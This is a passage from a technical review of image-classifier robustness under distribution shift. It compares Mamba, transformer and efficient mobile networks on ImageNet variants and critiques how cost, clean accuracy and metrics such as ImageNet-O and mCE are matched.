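One imbalance remains in the training, because DINO's recipe was developed largely on transformers and was applied to the Mamba network with few changes. A recipe tuned for Mamba might reduce the gap on ImageNet-R.

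### Mamba trained on captioned pictures

Two months later, *CLIMP* reported the opposite overall result. It used the CLIP method to train image encoders on 12 million captioned pictures, with the same number of epochs, batch size and image size for each. Its state-space encoder is VMamba, and its strongest transformer is RoPE-ViT, which encodes patch positions as rotations.

The study tested VMamba with two text encoders, Mamba-1 and Mamba-2. The Mamba-1 version has the two-point average lead over RoPE-ViT. The table shows the Mamba-2 version, for which the study also gives clean accuracy.

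| Test set | VMamba (%) | RoPE-ViT (%) | VMamba, retention ratio | RoPE-ViT, retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 43.5 | 40.7 | – | – |
| ImageNetV2 | 37.0 | 34.4 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet-R | 46.6 | 47.8 | 1.07 | 1.17 |
| ImageNet-A | 15.6 | 16.3 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 27.0 | 27.4 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| ImageNet-O | 49.8 | 40.1 | – | – |

VMamba leads by 2.6 points on ImageNetV2, slightly less than on clean images, so this lead shows no extra robustness. RoPE-ViT is ahead on the next three sets despite its lower clean accuracy, and dividing by clean accuracy widens its lead. Both networks average about 31.5% when ImageNet-O is excluded.

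It isn't clear what accuracy means on ImageNet-O, the set that decides the average. Hendrycks and colleagues built it from images of objects outside ImageNet-1k's 1,000 classes, so none of those labels is correct, to test whether a classifier becomes less confident on unfamiliar objects. *CLIMP* reports top-1 and top-5 accuracy on these images, which requires counting one class as correct for each image, but it doesn't specify that class in the main text.

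A higher score is better if the correct answer is the object's real class, chosen from a separate list of names. But if the correct answer is the ImageNet class that an earlier network wrongly assigned to the image, a higher score means the classifier repeats that network's mistake more often.

*CLIMP* reports that both VMamba versions beat a CLIP ViT-B/16 trained on two billion images, which scores 42.3% on ImageNet-O. The paper presents this as evidence that architecture can matter more than the amount of data. But Hesse and colleagues list a clean accuracy of 70% for a CLIP ViT-B/16 trained on the same data, far above VMamba's 43.5%. A network so much better at recognising ordinary objects should not normally do worse on unusual ones, so the ImageNet-O score may measure something other than recognition.

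The networks also differ in their text encoders. RoPE-ViT used LLaMA, a transformer language model, so the table compares two complete systems. *CLIMP* also swapped the text encoders and measured average accuracy on 28 classification datasets.

| Text encoder | VMamba (%) | RoPE-ViT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 26.1 | 27.3 |
| Mamba-2 | 26.9 | 27.4 |
| Mamba-1 | 29.6 | 28.1 |

When both image encoders are paired with LLaMA or Mamba-2, the transformer does better than VMamba. VMamba wins only with Mamba-1. The study attributes this to a benefit of combining two state-space models, which is possible, but then the results aren't due to the image encoder alone. The image encoders also started from weights trained on ImageNet-1k, so differences in that earlier training may have affected the comparison.

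### How a new architecture is presented in 2026

*Advancing Vision Transformer with Enhanced Spatial Priors* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows the current practice in papers on new architectures. It introduces EVT, a transformer that gives less weight to distant patches by multiplying the attention between two patches by $\gamma^{d}$, where $d$ is the straight-line distance between them and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1.

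Their main table groups networks by the number of arithmetic operations they need per image and gives each network's size and clean accuracy. In the group of about 4.5 billion operations, EVT-S has an accuracy of 84.4%, ConvNeXt-T 82.1% and Swin-T 81.3%. Results at the higher resolution of 384 pixels are marked, which helps readers avoid the easy mistake of comparing them directly with results at lower resolution. The groups are loose, though, and the one labelled as about 9 billion operations includes networks that need from 7.3 to 26.5 billion.

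Fan and colleagues also publish their training settings in detail, but they list AutoAugment in the settings table and RandAugment in the text. The other networks in the main table come from many papers, so the comparison matches the networks' computation more closely than their training.

The experiments on EVT's own parts are better controlled because they isolate one change, but they measure clean accuracy rather than robustness. The smallest EVT reaches 82.3% without any weighting by distance, 82.7% with weighting by distance along rows and columns, and 83.0% with weighting by straight-line distance. Adding distance weighting to an existing transformer, DeiT-B, raises its accuracy from 81.8% to 82.3%.

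Fan and colleagues test robustness on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. EVT-S leads Swin-T by 3.1 points on clean images, so the linear fit by Recht and colleagues predicts a lead of about 3.4 points on the MatchedFrequency version of ImageNetV2. A lead of that size would be useful in practice but would not show that weighting by distance makes a transformer more robust.

### Results that hold across tests and measures

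The two controlled Mamba studies differ on which architecture is better on average, but their results agree on some individual test sets. The table shows the transformer's lead over Mamba in percentage points, using the Mamba-2 version from *CLIMP*.

| Test set | *RNN as Linear Transformer* | *CLIMP* |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | +0.1 | −2.8 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.0 | −2.6 |
| ImageNet-R | +4.9 | +1.2 |
| ImageNet-A | +1.2 | +0.7 |
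| ImageNet-Sketch | −2.1 | +0.4 |

In both studies, the difference between the architectures is about the same on ImageNetV2 as on clean images. On ImageNet-R, the transformer leads in both studies, whether one compares accuracies or retention ratios, and by more than sampling error on 30,000 images would explain. It also leads in both on ImageNet-A, but by margins small enough to be partly due to chance.

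The evidence supports only the claim that these transformers handle the mixture of paintings, toys and sculptures in ImageNet-R somewhat better than these Mamba networks do. *CLIMP* suggests more broadly that transformers cope better with changes of style, but the ImageNet-Sketch results don't fit that explanation, since Mamba is ahead in one study and almost level in the other.

Hesse and colleagues found that transformers are on average more robust than CNNs, both on corruptions and on other domains. This lead doesn't depend on normalisation, but it varies with the networks compared, as Pinto and colleagues' results for ConvNeXt and Swin show. Some CNNs can therefore be more robust than some transformers of the same size, even if transformers lead on average.

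The most consistent result is that more pretraining data helps. Hesse and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet-21k raised clean accuracy and the corruption ratio in both families. Pinto and colleagues found that more pretraining data improved ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch, and that these gains were all larger than the differences between the two architectures.

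## Efficient architectures at matched cost

The CNNs and transformers that researchers match by size usually have tens of millions of parameters, but phones and cameras often need smaller networks. Whether these smaller networks look fragile depends on what a comparison holds equal, because that determines which networks they are compared with.

### What can be held equal

The number of parameters determines how much storage a network needs. The number of operations measures the arithmetic needed to process one image, and latency is how long that arithmetic takes on a particular chip with particular software. Memory has to hold both the parameters and the intermediate results. Training compute is the computation needed to train the network. Matching clean accuracy, though it isn't a resource, removes the main confounder in robustness scores.

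Parameters and operations can differ widely. Suppose a convolution has filters of $k$ by $k$ pixels, $c_{\text{in}}$ input channels, $c_{\text{out}}$ output channels and an output of $H$ by $W$ positions. Ignoring small terms, it has $P$ parameters and needs $M$ multiplications:

$$P=k^2c_{\text{in}}c_{\text{out}},\qquad M=P\,H\,W .$$

A three-by-three convolution with 256 input and 256 output channels has about 590,000 parameters. At 14 by 14 positions, it needs 116 million multiplications, and at 28 by 28 it needs 462 million. The first fully connected layer of VGG-11 uses each of its 103 million parameters only once, so it needs 103 million multiplications, fewer than the convolution at 14 by 14.

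Hesse and colleagues use the number of parameters as their only measure of efficiency. Parameter count, memory use and the theoretical number of operations have rank correlations above 0.85 with each other across their 326 models. Parameter counts are also easier to compare, since memory use depends on the implementation and counting operations requires adjustments for new kinds of layer. They did not check the correlation with latency, and they warn that parameter count alone can't fully describe efficiency.

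Even with a high rank correlation of 0.85, the two costs can put a pair of networks in opposite orders. If the costs were jointly normal, this would happen for about one pair in six. Such reversals would be most common among networks of similar size, which are the ones that a matched comparison pairs.

The EfficientNet family shows how much the choice of what to match matters. The family scales from B0, the smallest version, to B7 by increasing depth, width and image size together. The table pairs ResNet-50 with a different EfficientNet for each kind of match, using accuracies from Taori and colleagues. Their corruption score is an average across 38 settings, which include most of ImageNet-C's distortions twice, once from the published files and once computed in memory.

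| Held equal with ResNet-50 | Matching EfficientNet | Clean (%) | Corruption accuracy (%) | Lead over ResNet-50 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (about 76%) | B0 | 76.53 | 43.84 | 2.3 |
| Operations (about 4 billion) | B4 | 82.23 | 57.20 | 15.6 |
| Parameters (26 to 30 million) | B5 | 83.11 | 60.28 | 18.7 |

The 15.6 points matter to someone limited to a fixed number of operations, while the 2.3 points are more relevant to a researcher asking whether EfficientNet is unusually robust for its clean accuracy. Matching by parameters favors EfficientNet-B5, which processes larger images and needs more than twice as many operations as ResNet-50.

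### ShuffleNet, MobileNet, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0

The next table adds two networks designed for phones. Accuracies and effective robustness (points above the line fitted to standard networks) come from Taori and colleagues, and parameter counts from Hesse and colleagues.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean (%) | Corruption accuracy (%) | Retention ratio | Effective robustness, ImageNetV2 |
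|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNetV2 | 2 | 69.36 | 30.87 | 0.45 | −0.48 |
| MobileNetV2, anti-aliased | 4 | 72.62 | 34.46 | 0.47 | −0.56 |
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 76.13 | 41.59 | 0.55 | −0.77 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5 | 76.53 | 43.84 | 0.57 | −0.79 |

The MobileNetV2 here is a variant that blurs the image representation before shrinking it, which Taori and colleagues class as a robustness intervention. The blurring makes little difference to corruption robustness, since the ordinary MobileNetV2 scores 71.88% and 33.96%, which is also a ratio of 0.47.

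ShuffleNetV2 and MobileNetV2 have the lowest retention ratios, but their small size can't fully explain this, because EfficientNet-B0 has about a fifth of ResNet-50's parameters and a slightly higher ratio. The models also rank in the same order by retention ratio as by clean accuracy, and higher clean accuracy alone often raises the ratio.

On ImageNetV2, effective robustness differs by 0.31 points across the four networks, well within sampling error. ShuffleNetV2 is less accurate than ResNet-50 on these new photographs, but the gap is about as large as expected from its clean accuracy. The evidence for fragility therefore comes only from corrupted images.

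Networks with nearly the same clean accuracy as ShuffleNetV2 provide a better test.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean (%) | Corruption accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 133 | 69.02 | 28.61 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 2 | 69.36 | 30.87 |
| ResNet-18 | 12 | 69.76 | 35.01 |
| GoogLeNet | 7 | 69.78 | 38.84 |

ShuffleNetV2 trails ResNet-18 by four points and GoogLeNet by eight, so it loses more accuracy under corruption than some networks with equal clean accuracy. But it beats VGG-11, which has more than 60 times as many parameters.

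A fitted line extends this check to networks with other clean accuracies. For the five standard ResNets in the data, from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152, a least-squares fit gives

$$S=1.404\,C-63.1 .$$

The phone networks ShuffleNetV2, the ordinary MobileNetV2 and MnasNet lie 3.4 to 3.9 points below this line. EfficientNet-B0 is only 0.5 points below it, and NASNet-A Mobile, also designed for phones, is 3.9 points above it. The line is based on only five networks, so it is uncertain, and ResNet-50 itself lies 2.2 points below it. Still, some phone networks, but not all, seem to handle corruptions worse than expected from their clean accuracy.

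We can't tell from these results whether the design or the training is responsible. EfficientNet-B0 reaches 49.9% on corruptions when trained with AutoAugment and AdvProp, which adds adversarially altered images. That is six points more than the standard version, with almost the same clean accuracy. DeepAugment and AugMix raise ResNet-50's score by about 17 points, more than the 13-point gap between ShuffleNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0. Taori and colleagues did not test a ShuffleNet trained with any of these methods.

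### Size, family and training

Hesse and colleagues' results include some networks that differ in fewer respects. The table below includes LeViT-384, which combines convolution with attention. The last two columns are again ratios of shifted to clean accuracy.

| Network | Training images | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Corruption ratio | Out-of-domain ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
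| EfficientNet-B5 | ImageNet-1k | 30 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| LeViT-384 | ImageNet-1k | 39 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | ImageNet-1k | 9 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| EfficientNet-B2, semi-supervised | ImageNet-1k and 300 million others | 9 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

Comparing the two B2 networks shows the effect of training most clearly, because they have the same architecture. Training with the extra images raises out-of-domain accuracy from about 51% to 59%. The semi-supervised B2 is about ten points more accurate out of domain than B5, although it has less than a third of B5's parameters and slightly lower clean accuracy. Some of the extra images may be drawings or other renditions, which would improve accuracy on these test sets.

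B2 and B5, both trained only on ImageNet-1k, differ mainly in size, and the larger B5 has the lower ratios. B5 and LeViT-384 have the same clean accuracy but belong to different families, and LeViT-384 leads by 0.12 on corruptions. Both conclusions depend on B5's corruption ratio, which looks doubtful compared with those of the rest of its family.

| EfficientNet | Supervised, Taori and colleagues | Supervised, Hesse and colleagues | Semi-supervised, Hesse and colleagues |
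|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| B1 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| B2 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| B3 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| B4 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| B5 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.76 |

The ratio rises steadily with size in the first and last columns of numbers, but in the middle column the smallest network has by far the highest ratio. The two studies average different corruptions, but the ratios for ResNet-50, MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2 are only 0.03 to 0.04 higher in Taori and colleagues' data. Adjusting B5's ratio by the same amount would bring it to about 0.69, enough to erase LeViT-384's lead.

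Image size may be part of the cause. The published ImageNet-C images are 224 pixels wide and must be enlarged for the larger EfficientNets, which take larger inputs. But the semi-supervised EfficientNets come in the same sizes and don't show this pattern. The supervised weights may come from different training runs, or the evaluation may have handled some of them incorrectly. B5 and LeViT-384 are a poor basis for comparing the two families until someone retests those two models.

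### ImageNet+

A small network can also become more robust by learning from larger ones. Faghri, Pouransari and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforce Data, Multiply Impact*, created a version of ImageNet, called ImageNet+, that makes this cheap. Ordinary distillation runs a large teacher network at every training step. ImageNet+ contains the teacher's answers in advance:

1. The researchers generated 400 randomly altered versions of each training image.
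2. They ran these through four large CNNs pretrained on Instagram pictures, and combined the predictions.
3. They stored the ten most probable classes for each version, along with the settings needed to recreate it. This takes 61 gigabytes.
4. A new network trains on the recreated images and learns to reproduce the stored probabilities.

They chose this group of teachers after testing 80 pretrained networks and several groups. The most accurate single network was usually not the best teacher.

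| Network | Clean accuracy, ImageNet (%) | Clean accuracy, ImageNet+ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-Large | 75.8 | 77.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.4 | 82.0 |
| Swin-T | 81.3 | 84.0 |

Training on ImageNet+ takes about as long as training on ImageNet for the same number of steps, so the two columns match in the user's training compute. They don't match in total compute, because somebody had to pretrain the teachers and run them on about 512 million altered images. Users share that extra compute, but it matters when crediting a result to an architecture. For example, MobileNetV3-Large trained with ImageNet+ beats a ResNet-50 trained with the older 76% recipe, but trails ResNet-50 by 4.1 points when both use ImageNet+.

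ResNet-50 gains more under distribution shift than on clean images, improving by 3.5 points on ImageNetV2 and 10.0 on ImageNet-R, compared with 1.7 on clean images. The straight line that Recht and colleagues fitted to older CNNs predicts a gain of only 1.9 points on ImageNetV2, leaving about 1.6 unexplained. These may come from ResNet-50's teachers, since Instagram-trained networks like them were also about 1.5 points above the line in Taori and colleagues' tests. The gain on ImageNet-R may be partly due to renditions among the Instagram pictures.

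For MobileNetV3 and Swin-T, Faghri and colleagues report improvements of up to 20% on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C. The size of a gain on ImageNet-C depends on whether it is measured in accuracy or in 100 − mCE, a score where higher is better. AlexNet scores 0 and ResNet-50 scores 23.3, although they classify about 21% and 39% of the corrupted images correctly. Because the mCE is relative to AlexNet's errors, which average about 79%, ten extra points of accuracy on every corruption raise the score by about 13 points. A gain in 100 − mCE also shouldn't be averaged with accuracy gains on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, because the units differ.

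ImageNet+ also shows why one training recipe may not suit networks of every size. In tests of several augmentation strengths, small CNNs such as MobileNet did not benefit from the harder settings, probably because of their limited capacity, while transformers did best with the hardest, so the published version is a compromise. A comparison that gives every network strong augmentation may therefore put the smallest ones at a disadvantage.

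### Mobile networks with attention

Several recent networks for phones, such as FastViT, EfficientFormer and TinyViT, use low-compute local operations in their early layers and attention in later ones. The table compares them with CNNs of similar size, all trained only on ImageNet-1k. The last two columns show Hesse and colleagues' ratios multiplied by clean accuracy.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean (%) | Corruption accuracy (%) | Out-of-domain accuracy (%) |
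|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 12 | 70 | 33 | 39 |
| RegNet-y-1.6gf | 11 | 78 | 42 | 42 |
| FastViT-SA12 | 12 | 81 | 51 | 46 |
| EfficientFormer-L1 | 12 | 81 | 51 | 46 |
| TinyViT-11M | 11 | 82 | 57 | 52 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 29 | 83 | 54 | 50 |
| FastViT-SA36 | 32 | 83 | 59 | 52 |
| EfficientFormer-L3 | 31 | 83 | 57 | 54 |

FastViT and EfficientFormer are about equally robust at both sizes. Their lead over ResNet-18 is large, but ResNet-18 is already 11 points behind on clean images. ConvNeXt-T is a better control for the larger versions because it has the same clean accuracy. The larger versions lead ConvNeXt-T by three to five points on corruptions and two to four out of domain, but the networks' training recipes differ, which could explain gaps of this size. More data again has a larger effect out of domain. Pretraining TinyViT-11M on ImageNet-21k raises its out-of-domain accuracy from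 52% to 61%.

Among even smaller networks, whether transformers score higher than convolutional networks depends on the type of distribution shift. DeiT-T, a plain transformer with 6 million parameters, and MobileNetV2, a convolutional network with 4 million, both have a clean accuracy of 72%. DeiT-T classifies about 44% of corrupted images correctly and MobileNetV2 about 32%. Part of the gap may come from DeiT's strong augmentation. DeiT-T also needs about four times as many operations, although the two networks are close in size. On out-of-domain images, PiT-T, a transformer with 5 million parameters, and MobileNetV3-Large, a convolutional network with 6 million, both score about 43%.

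MobileCLIP, a family of small vision-language models from 2024, has less reliable results. The three smallest versions, S0 to S2, keep only 15% to 19% of their clean accuracy on corrupted images, while the B version keeps 66%, although all four were trained on the same captioned images. S0 would classify about 10% of the corrupted images correctly, roughly half of AlexNet's score, which is hard to believe for a model with 68% clean accuracy. S0's parameter count of 54 million is also misleading because it includes a text encoder, which needs to run only once for a fixed list of classes.

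The evidence on MobileViT is weaker still. Rahman and Lee (2023) tested 58 networks in *Out of Distribution Performance of State of Art Vision Model* and found that MobileViT had the lowest accuracy on ImageNet-A. But MobileViT comes in several sizes, with clean accuracies from about 69% to 78%, and ImageNet-A scores rise steeply with clean accuracy, so the low score could be due to testing a small version.

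Rahman and Lee also seem to have paired some shifted scores with clean scores from other versions of a network. They list ConvNeXt with 87.8% on clean images, 35.79% on ImageNet-A and 51.71% on ImageNet-R. The two shifted scores match those that Pinto and colleagues found for ConvNeXt-B trained only on ImageNet-1k, but that model's clean accuracy is 83.7%. TinyNet, a small CNN, is listed with lower clean accuracy than EfficientNet (59.9% versus 77.1%) but higher accuracy on both ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. Dividing shifted accuracy by clean accuracy would therefore make TinyNet look exceptionally robust.

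The scores on the shifted datasets can still be compared with each other. MnasNet, FBNet, SPNASNet and GhostNet, four CNNs designed to need little computation, score between 33.2% and 34.4% on ImageNet-R and between 20.9% and 21.7% on ImageNet-Sketch. The differences between their designs evidently have little effect on how well the networks recognise drawings and other renditions.
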